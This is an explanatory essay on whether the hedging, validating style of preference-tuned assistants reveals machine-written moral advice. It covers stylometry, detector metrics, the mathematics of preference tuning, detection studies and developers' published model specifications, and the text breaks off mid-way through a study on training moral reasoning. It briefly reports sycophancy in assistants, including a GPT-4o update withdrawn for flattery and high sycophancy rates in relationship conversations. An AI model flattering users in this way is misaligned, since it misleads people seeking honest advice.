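# Whether the style of preference-tuned AI models reveals that moral advice was written by a machine

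## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train them further on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. Models trained this way often have a recognisable style. Their prose is polished, meaning error-free, orderly and evenly fluent. They hedge, using words such as "might" to make a recommendation less firm. They show balance by presenting several sides of a conflict, and they offer validation by affirming the feelings or worth of the person asking. People bring these systems moral problems, and the question is whether this style shows that a machine wrote a given piece of moral advice.

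In an invented case, a woman discovers that her brother, who looks after their elderly mother, has been paying his rent from their mother's bank account. She asks online whether to tell their mother. A blunt forum commenter writes: "He's stealing from her. Tell your mum tonight and get his name off that account. You're not the one wrecking this family." An AI assistant writes: "I'm sorry you're carrying this. It makes sense that you feel torn between your brother and your mother. It might be worth talking to him first, since there may be pressures you can't see, though your mother also deserves to know what happens to her money. Wanting to be fair to both of them says a lot about you."

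The second reply's style is evidence that a machine wrote it only if assistants write like this more often than the people who might have answered. A family counsellor or a cautious aunt might also sound this way. Real pairs of replies can look much like the invented one. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) opens with a man who resents that the cost of a house will fall on him and not his girlfriend. The top forum comment called him selfish and told him to break up with her for her own sake. A model thanked him for his openness and sorted his worries under headings. Van Nuenen chose that forum because its voting system favours directness and certainty, so the contrast probably overstates the difference between models and human advisers in general.

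### Three questions, and two kinds of moral text

Whether a machine wrote a text is easy to confuse with two other questions, which machine wrote it and whether training on preferences gave it its style. Telling human from machine writing is usually called machine-text detection, while authorship attribution means deciding which of several candidate authors or models wrote a text. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) treats detection as simpler than identifying a particular model. It also considers text that a person and a model wrote together, which fits neither the human nor the machine label.

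Success at either task does not settle the question about preferences, because a detector might separate people from assistants by a grammatical habit that the model had before anyone rated its answers. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) treated each model as an author with its own stylistic fingerprint, a pattern of wording or grammar frequent enough to help identify the source. They found models tuned for chat easier to detect than those without such tuning, which suggests that tuning adds something recognisable. But chat tuning can combine several kinds of training, so the comparison does not isolate preferences as the cause.

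Moral advice, which answers "what should I do?", also needs to be distinguished from moral judgement, which answers "is this wrong?", usually with a reason. Most experiments on whether people can recognise machine morality use judgements. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked undergraduates and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. In one, a man who wants money for drugs holds a passer-by at gunpoint. Nobody in that exercise is seeking comfort or help with a decision, so the answers have little reason to include validation or hedged recommendations. Results from such texts therefore apply only partly to advice for the woman with the thieving brother.

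The experiment adapted the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if human judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. The moral version limits the conversation to morality. Allen and colleagues wanted a way to judge whether a machine is a moral agent without first agreeing on which ethical theory is right. But they saw that a machine could give itself away by being better than people, so they also proposed a comparative version in which judges say which answer is morally better. The machine passes if its answers do at least as well as the human ones.

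The two versions can give opposite results on the same texts, as they did for GPT-4. Aharoni and colleagues found that judges rated its answers higher but also identified them as machine-written more often than chance. Only the identification version bears directly on authorship. Philosophers still dispute whether either version measures anything moral. Bohn defended the idea in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot published a paper on it in 2024, and Bohn defended it again in 2025.

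### How an assistant gets its training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the usual stages of training. Developers begin with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, which continues a passage rather than answering someone. In Lambert's example, a large base model from Meta received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. A model with the later training, from the openly documented Tülu series that Lambert worked on, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

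Supervised fine-tuning produces much of that change. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers, still one fragment of text at a time. The model learns to answer questions, but it may also pick up some of the writers' habits, so a recognisable style can begin before any rater has compared two answers.

In preference tuning, a rater compares two whole replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores how much people would prefer a given answer. They then adjust the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a mathematical penalty for moving too far from its starting version. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. With either method, raters don't have to explain their choices, so the training can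 pick up qualities as hard to pin down as warmth. Lambert illustrates this with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then gives much the same advice. The practical content barely differs, so a rater who prefers one of them is mostly choosing a tone.

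Lambert describes this stage as largely about style, with a smaller gain in ability. In *Lecture 1* of an accompanying course, Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI rather than people. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains models on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. A program can't check whether the woman should tell her mother, but this stage may still change a model's prose as a side effect.

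Developers run these stages in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what later training does to language models, lists the stages for several open models. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then training on the checkable tasks. Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and one version of OLMo 3 7B went straight from base model to reinforcement learning. The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus released a copy of the model from each stage, so anyone can put the woman's question to every copy and see at which stage the sympathy and the "might" appear. Outsiders usually cannot do this with a commercial assistant, because they have only the finished product.

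### Stylometry and the Federalist Papers

Stylometry is the statistical measurement of writing style. Its most famous success concerns the Federalist Papers, political essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written the same twelve essays. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) used word counts to try to determine which of them wrote each one.

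Obvious measures such as average sentence length were useless, since Hamilton's was 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Words with a strong meaning, such as "war", were misleading because their rates depend on the essay's subject. Filler words such as "by", "to", "of" and "on" worked. The best single clue was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Filler words appear at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject, and the most common ones occur often enough to give useful counts. Writers also pay them little attention. In *The Exact Analysis of Text*, an introduction to the reissue of Mosteller and Wallace's book, Nerbonne (2007) attributes the continuing trust in frequent words to the unconscious tendencies they reflect.

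The reasoning from counts to authors matters as much as the choice of words. Mosteller and Wallace explain it with a simplified example. Suppose Hamilton writes "also" once in four thousand words and Madison once in two thousand, and a disputed essay of 2,000 words contains it four times. The chance of that count is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did. The evidence therefore favours Madison by about ten to one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. It does not yet give the odds that Madison is the author, which also depend on what one believed beforehand:

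final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who began undecided now favours Madison by 10 to 1, while someone who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton still favours Hamilton by about 100 to 1.

One word rarely settles who wrote a text, but modest likelihood ratios from many words can multiply into a large one. Mosteller and Wallace used thirty words as evidence and attributed all twelve disputed Federalist essays to Madison. Their weakest case was No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 for Madison after they lowered the odds to account for their approximations.

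Mosteller and Wallace had two candidates, and roughly 94,000 words that Hamilton had certainly written and 114,000 from Madison. A stranger's reply on a forum is short and could come from anybody. The effect of length can be calculated from "upon", the best clue in their study, which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about 1/6 times per thousand. The calculation assumes that occurrences of the word follow the Poisson distribution, the standard law for rare events, which fitted Hamilton's use of it rather well. If a text of *w* thousand words contains no "upon", the likelihood ratio in favour of Madison is *e* to the power *w* × (3 − 1/6). That is nearly 290 to 1 for an essay of 2,000 words, but less than 2 to 1 for a reply of 200 words.

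### Two figures for judging a detector

Software that detects machine text commonly gives each text a score, with higher scores meaning more machine-like. Suppose three human texts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and three machine texts score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair a machine text with a human one, and the machine text scores higher in eight of them, all except 0.5 against 0.7. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs in which the machine text scores higher, here 8/9 or about 0.89. It is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

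The user of the detector has to pick a cut-off before accusing anyone. If every text scoring above 0.4 is labelled machine-written, the detector catches all three machine texts but also flags one of the three human texts. The false positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly labelled as machine-written, is then one third. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 lowers that rate to zero, but the detector then misses one machine text. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases, so a falsely accused writer cannot work out from a good AUROC alone how likely the mistake was. Neither the AUROC nor the false positive rate takes the initial odds into account.

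### What must hold for style to reveal the author

For the manner of a piece of moral advice to show reliably whether a machine wrote it, five conditions have to hold together.

1. Training leaves marks. The output of tuned models must differ from human writing in some stable way. If the claim is about preference tuning in particular, the marks must also appear or grow at that stage.
2. The marks appear in moral advice. A fingerprint measured in essays or news stories might be missing from a reply about a mother's bank account. Here van Nuenen offers direct evidence, since four models answering 11,565 relationship posts hedged and validated far more than the forum's top commenters. Van Nuenen is careful about the cause and calls safety training only "one plausible contributor", alongside the averaging of training data and the general design of assistants.
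3. Human advisers lack the marks, or show them much less often. The answer depends on which humans. Counsellors learn to acknowledge feelings and to avoid issuing orders, and a comparison with forum regulars says little about them.
4. The marks suffice for a single text. Averages over thousands of replies can differ enormously while individual replies overlap. McGovern and colleagues, whose simple classifiers did very well on samples of 300 to 500 words, warn that shorter texts may carry too little signal. They also discourage teachers from trusting any classifier's verdict on one student's work.
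5. The marks survive ordinary changes of prompt and editing. The Federalist study shows what a small edit can do. Essay No. 58 had an "upon" in the newspaper version that was missing from the book edition. Putting it back cuts the odds for Madison about sixteenfold. They remain in the millions to one, because the essay runs to 2,100 words and has many other clues in it. A reply of three sentences has no such reserve, and its sender can simply ask the model to be blunt.

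A failure of the fifth condition matters less than a failure of the third. If the fifth fails, a one-line instruction can remove the marks, so a blunt reply proves nothing about its author, but a reply full of marks may still be evidence of a machine. If the third fails, careful human advisers write the same way, so a reply full of marks also loses most of its value as evidence.

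## How preference tuning gives a model a recognisable style

Preference tuning can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the assistant. The mathematics behind this is short and also predicts which habits will grow and which will stay rare.

Suppose a rater sees two replies to the woman whose brother pays his rent from their mother's account. Both give the same advice, but one opens with "It might be worth talking to him first" and the other with "Talk to him first". One rater's choice between them means little, but if raters choose the hedged reply in 62% of thousands of such pairs, training can teach the model to hedge.

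### From choices to a score

A reward model turns choices into scores. Most use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, the chance that a rater chooses A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring reply a 62% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change these probabilities. Each pair in the training data adds a loss of −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is large when the rejected reply has the higher score. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss.

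Raters don't give reasons for their choices, so if the chosen replies contain more hedges than the rejected ones, hedging will tend to raise a reply's score. This is true whether the raters liked the hedges, didn't notice them, or liked something else that usually comes with them.

### From a score to a habit

If the assistant only had to earn a high average score, its best policy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if that answer scored well only because of an error in the reward model. The penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning, limits this. The full objective is:

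maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the assistant and the reference model give that answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the assistant's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalises that divergence.

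The best policy follows from a simple balancing argument. Each answer is worth r − β log(π/π_ref), its reward minus its share of the penalty. If one answer were worth more than another, the assistant could gain by giving it more often, which would raise its penalty until the advantage disappeared. At the optimum all answers are therefore worth the same, and solving for π gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

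The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still need scaling to add up to one. Tuning multiplies the probability the reference model gives each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Direct preference optimization is designed to produce the same policy.

Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers open with a hedge, a hedge adds 0.5 to the reward, β is 0.25, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The odds of a hedged opening start at 1 to 4. Tuning multiplies them by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which makes them 7.4 to 4, so about 65% of the tuned model's answers open with a hedge. That is more than three times the original share, even though raters chose the hedged reply only 62% of the time. A weaker penalty makes the effect larger. With β at 0.1 the share would be 97%, and with β at 1 it would be only 29%.

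Preference tuning also makes habits appear together more often. If a fifth of reference answers open with a hedge and, independently, a fifth include a validating sentence, 4% do both. If each feature earns the same half-point of reward, the share doing both rises to 42%. But a feature found in one reference answer in ten thousand would rise to only about seven in ten thousand. Preference tuning of this strength amplifies habits the model already has, so the examples used in supervised fine-tuning still matter a great deal.

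A model's strong stylistic habit can still be weak evidence that it wrote a particular text. If human advisers open with a hedge 20% of the time and the assistant does so 65% of the time, a hedged opening favours the assistant by a likelihood ratio of only about three.

These figures describe the optimum of a formula. Real training stops short of that optimum, and the reward model makes errors, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

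### What reward models score highly

The formula works for any feature, so the style depends on which features are rewarded. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible. They then reversed the exaggeration in a second rewrite to make the comparison version, so that both texts showed the effects of rewriting. Four reward models and three commercial assistants acting as judges compared the versions, and three people judged each pair.

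The version with a list won 89.5% of the comparisons and the padded version 60.1%. People also liked lists, so the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. They differed more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, and an average of 39.4% of the time across all five features.

To find the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human choices that all four reward models had trained on. When only one of two replies contained a list, raters had picked the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, only slightly more than half. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. A reward model can therefore amplify a slight imbalance in its data, and the assistant's own tuning can then amplify it again.

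The questions used to test flattery contained an opinion, such as a suggestion that modern art is lazy, and the flattering answers praised the question and agreed with it. People chose the flattering answers about 50% of the time, and reward models did so about as often. The commercial assistants chose them roughly 75 to 85% of the time. Lambert notes that much preference data now comes from AI judges, and these results suggest that such data could make an assistant more flattering than human ratings would.

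None of the five features quite matches the marks of moral advice. Agreeing that modern art is lazy differs from telling a worried woman that her feelings make sense. The questions that tested vagueness were about language-processing research, where a vague answer is a bad one, but a hedge about a brother's motives may be accurate. The study's results make it plausible that hedging and validation earn reward, but the study did not measure either.

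Preference tuning also rewards familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that people tend to prefer text that is easy to process and fits their expectations. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair had equal ratings for correctness, but the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability still tended to be rated more helpful overall.

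The equations in *Verbalized Sampling* treat the reward as true quality plus α × log π_ref, where α measures the strength of the bias. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the policy formula gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which favours answers that were already common. If γ is 3, for example, an opening that was twice as likely as another becomes eight times as likely, even when the two are equally good. Such ties must be frequent in moral advice, since a reply to the woman's question could begin with many decent sentences. Typicality bias would push an assistant towards the most expected of them.

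### Less variety between answers

A model that keeps choosing the expected answer will give similar answers when asked again. Researchers have measured this loss of diversity many times, but they disagree about which training stage causes it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced the loss to preference optimization, not supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, show that the stage responsible can change with the data, even when the sequence of methods stays the same.

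Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. Two of its branches go through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Think branch learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct branch used a broader mix of sources. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

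In the Think branch, fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity and preference optimization removed another 4%. In the Instruct branch, the losses were 38% and 23%. The branches ended with similar shares of the original diversity, 34% for Think and 38% for Instruct. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93%. The comparison is flawed because the Instruct branch started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model, but it still rules out the idea that preference tuning causes all the loss of diversity.

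Of the 15 tasks, prompts about contested values are the closest to moral advice, and they showed one of the steepest losses of variety, 78% in the Think branch. The narrowing was more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts in the Think branch, a measure of varied vocabulary that corrects for length rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model told much the same story in many different ways. Someone who asked an assistant about the brother sixteen times might notice the sameness, but a reader with only one reply would have nothing to compare it with.

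Other results range from extreme narrowing to none. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when choosing among options that should have been equally likely. By contrast, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary more than the human writing they are supposed to match.

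Narrowing sometimes leaves a mark visible in a single text. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four small current models for 20,000 stories, with bare requests such as "Write a story." Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times more frequent there than in a collection of contemporary novels. They could inspect the training data of one of the four models, from the Olmo 3 family. Of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the eleven words most typical of the machine stories. The share of stories containing such a word was 3.0% in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data.

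A model can have a very strong habit even when few examples of it appear in the tuning data, as the amplification formula would predict. Hamilton and Mimno counted lighthouses only in the preferred story of each pair, and the rejected stories might have contained just as many, so the figures do not show that raters liked lighthouses. The case is also hard to explain by typicality bias, since Elias is rare in the base model's training text. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that tuning may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, leaving bland lighthouse stories as a safe choice, but they did not test this.

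### Does tuning make a model easier to detect?

If preference tuning raises the scores that a reward model gives a model's answers, those answers may score higher than human writing, because people do not write to raise that score. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, used this idea to build a detector. They first used the scores of an existing reward model, without further training, to separate stories by GPT-4 from human stories, and the AUROC was 92.8%. Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, reached 96.1% on the same stories. After Lee and colleagues trained the reward model further to score machine text above human text, their detector reached 98.8%.

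The unmodified reward model had not been trained to detect machine text. Its success shows that GPT-4's stories had more of the qualities that earn reward than the human stories did, but not that preference tuning put those qualities there. The human stories came from a collection of answers to writing prompts, and a reward model might also score a professional's careful prose higher than an amateur's. Using the score to compare an assistant's advice with a counsellor's would raise the same problem. The trained detector worked better on some assistants than on others, scoring 98.7% on news texts for GPT-4 but 74.5% for Google's Gemini Pro.

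A better test follows one model through its training. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, did this with Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. They compared the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after preference tuning with a reward model and a KL penalty. One set of models learned to follow general instructions and another to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Xu and Zubiaga then ran Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero, a commercial detector that learned from labelled examples, on the output. The AUROC figures were:

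| Task and detector | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On instructions, both detectors improved by about the same amount at each stage. On questions, preference tuning either made no difference or made the text harder to detect. Xu and Zubiaga conclude that preference tuning tends to make text more detectable, but only the instruction half of their table supports that.

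The supporting result comes from the instruction task, which is the weaker comparison. Its human texts were expert answers from PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical questions, while its machine texts answered everyday requests, such as which soil suits a cactus. A detector could therefore score well partly by responding to the difference in subject. In the question task, both the human and the machine answers came from Stack Exchange questions, so the subjects matched. The preferences in the instruction task came from language models imitating human raters, while those in the question task came from real users' votes. The question task is also an imperfect test, because computer code in the Stack Exchange answers may have made GPTZero less accurate.

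Some of the rise on instructions may also reflect length rather than style, because both detectors generally do better on longer texts. The base model's answer about the cactus was one short sentence, the fine-tuned answer was two sentences and the preference-tuned answer was four. Xu and Zubiaga also found less varied wording after each stage, with the share of distinct word sequences falling from 0.42 to 0.24 and then 0.18, but longer texts contain more repetition anyway.

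The study used only 100 texts of each kind. At that sample size, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about ±0.06, so Fast-DetectGPT's fall from 0.89 to 0.84 could be chance. Fine-tuning for the instruction task also used answers written by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.80 may come from learning to write like another model before preference tuning. Llama-7B is also far behind current assistants. The study gives at most a reason to suspect preference tuning, and it suggests that the effect varies with the task.

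### Comparing base and tuned models in 2026

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) later studied newer models in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They gave base models and their tuned versions the same human-written openings from news articles, college essays, opinion pieces, fiction and scientific abstracts. To control for length, they kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. They also removed garbled text from the base models' output.

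The commercial detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts as machine-written, but only 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% of the tuned models' texts and 2.9% of the base models'. Fast-DetectGPT did not follow this pattern, and it was also less reliable on human writing. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) independently found that GPTZero and Pangram often classify base-model text as human, but not tuned-model text.

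Base models and their tuned versions are both machines, so these two detectors must be responding largely to what happens after pre-training. That may be because their makers trained them mostly on text from assistants, but tuning also changes the prose itself. Anand and colleagues measured this without a detector, using the length of the word sequences that a text shares with a large collection of writing from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, human texts shared the longest sequences, base models' texts shorter ones and tuned models' texts the shortest.

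Part of the gap comes from how the models were prompted. Base models continued a passage, while tuned models got the same opening inside a chat format. When Anand and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of three models the same plain text, detection rates were still higher for the tuned versions, by 30.8 points for a Qwen model, 50.7 for a Llama model and 89.9 for a Gemma model. This is strong evidence that tuning itself raises detection rates, although the tuned models also wrote noticeably worse without their usual format, which may have affected the scores.

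Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes instead that tuning does not create the AI style. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headings, lists, stock phrases and hedges, in text from four pairs of base and tuned models, and found no statistically significant difference between base and tuned models in how far the features departed from their rates in human text. The data are too noisy to support that conclusion. In three of the four pairs the average departure grew after tuning, in one case from 8 times the human rate to 105 times. A few features with very high values dominate such averages, so even a large real difference could fail a significance test.

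Mahapatra suggests instead that some of the "AI style" may be the style of explanatory writing. Base models learn from every kind of document, but people mostly ask assistants to explain things, and explanations have more headings and lists than fiction. In Mahapatra's counts, the models' hedging averaged 83% of the human rate, so the heavy hedging that van Nuenen measured in relationship advice may appear only in response to certain kinds of question.

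### Separating preferences from other causes

Anand and colleagues show that training after the base stage changes a model's style, at least in essays, news and fiction. They acknowledge that their comparisons do not show which part of that training is responsible.

The strongest alternative explanation for the style is the fine-tuning examples, since a model can pick up a sympathetic, orderly manner by imitating them. Copies of the model saved after each training stage can show whether a habit was there before preference tuning, but they leave some doubt about its cause because each stage changes both the data and the method. Karouzos and colleagues narrowed down the cause further by comparing versions of a model trained with the same sequence of methods on different data.

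Synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models, can pass one assistant's style on to another. To test for this, researchers need two versions of the same base model, one fine-tuned on answers written by people and the other on machine answers to the same questions. If the training data is public, they can also search it for a particular habit, as Hamilton and Mimno did with the lighthouses.

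The base model's training text also contributes to the style. Freeburg (2026) argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that documents full of headings and lists leave the model with a tendency to structure its text, which later tuning can strengthen or weaken. In one Llama model, tuning removed the few em dashes that the base version produced. A stylistic feature already present in the base model cannot have originated in preference tuning, even if tuning made it more frequent.

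To isolate the effect of the raters' choices, a developer could tune two copies of a fine-tuned model on the same pairs of answers, one with the real choices and the other with the choices shuffled at random. If only the copy tuned on real choices hedged more, the preferences would be the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something similar with reward models. They added pairs in which the jargon-filled, vague or padded answer lost, then retrained the models. The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This shows that changing the preference data changes what earns reward, but they did not tune an assistant and examine its prose.

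A commercial assistant's style can also come from its system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's message. An instruction to be warm and avoid taking sides could produce the reply to the woman even if raters had no influence on it. Sending her question to the same model with and without the instruction would test this, but users of a finished product usually cannot remove the instruction.

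## How developers deliberately set a model's voice on moral questions

Developers also choose part of an assistant's manner deliberately, through training as well as system prompts. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to reproduce a long account of its core values that did not appear in its system prompt. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic quickly confirmed using the document in training and published it in full in January 2026. The document is more than ten times as long as the model's published system prompt. Sending the woman's question to Claude without a system prompt would therefore remove only a small part of Anthropic's influence on the reply.

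### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Several developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing them. In the online edition of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude.

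*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, roles that serve people across deep moral divides. On questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion, it asks Claude to give balanced information in neutral terms and, by default, to keep its own opinion to itself. Claude may decline to give that opinion even when a user asks. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, and the document warns against "false balance".

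They also warn against empty caution. Claude should be "diplomatically honest" and not "dishonestly diplomatic", so it can put a hard truth kindly but should not be vague to avoid giving offence. Needless caveats, unrequested moralising and flattery all count as failures. In the brother's case, how much a son deserves for looking after his mother is a contested question, but whether he may take her money without telling her is much less contested. A model that followed the constitution closely would give a balanced answer to the first question and a fairly direct answer to the second.

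OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026 and introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model, now called GPT in the Spec, should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side when someone asks, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. On paper, that gives GPT somewhat more room than Claude to give an opinion on request. Caveats have a place when they reflect real doubt, since the value of honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

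OpenAI also limits how far GPT should steer a decision. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but "its role is to support that process", and the user decides. GPT might tell the woman how silence could harm her mother without telling her what she must do.

The October revision removed most of the detailed rules on style. Citing the changelog, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that style should now depend more on users' preferences. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treated some values as style. Earlier versions included instructions to be kind, love humanity and be curious, which the revision cut or reduced. If Mowshowitz is right, a rule about tone and a rule about caring for people can lead a model to write the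 same warm sentence, so the warmth may remain after one of the rules is dropped.

Both companies admit that their models fall short of these aims. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure the gap. According to figures that Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement, in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Many people's moral problems concern relationships, so the documents are a poor guide to what an assistant will write to the woman.

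### How written aims enter training

Anthropic published the basic method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. If the principle is to avoid moralising, for example, the model might object to a sentence telling the woman that silence would make her complicit. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model instead of a human rater picks which of two answers fits the principle better.

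Anthropic uses its current constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Training amplifies the preferences in these rankings just as it turns raters' mild preferences into strong habits, so a sentence in the constitution can lead to a habit in the model's wording.

Character training applies the same approach to personality. In an open version, *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote trait lists for 11 personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one, and trained three open models on them. A model with the trait list in its prompt generated the preferred answers, and the model in training generated the rejected ones. The trained models then wrote reflections on their own character, which served as further training examples.

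To measure the result, the researchers had each model repeatedly choose which of two traits to display, and inferred its preferences from those choices. The preferences shifted clearly towards the intended persona. The trained characters also withstood prompts designed to break them better than characters set by a system prompt, and scores on general ability tests barely changed. A developer can therefore give a model a voice that users cannot easily override.

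Training rewards can override a developer's written aims. OpenAI's Spec already had a section against sycophancy in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) discusses in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

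### Training a model to win moral arguments

A developer could reward good moral reasoning, rather than specify a personality, and hope that good judgement follows. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma 4 model and recorded how its prose changed.

The researchers took dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A larger model extracted each conflict and wrote it in formal logic as a premise and two duties. A logic solver checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, so that no answer could succeed by proposing an easy compromise. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and told the model which theory to argue from.

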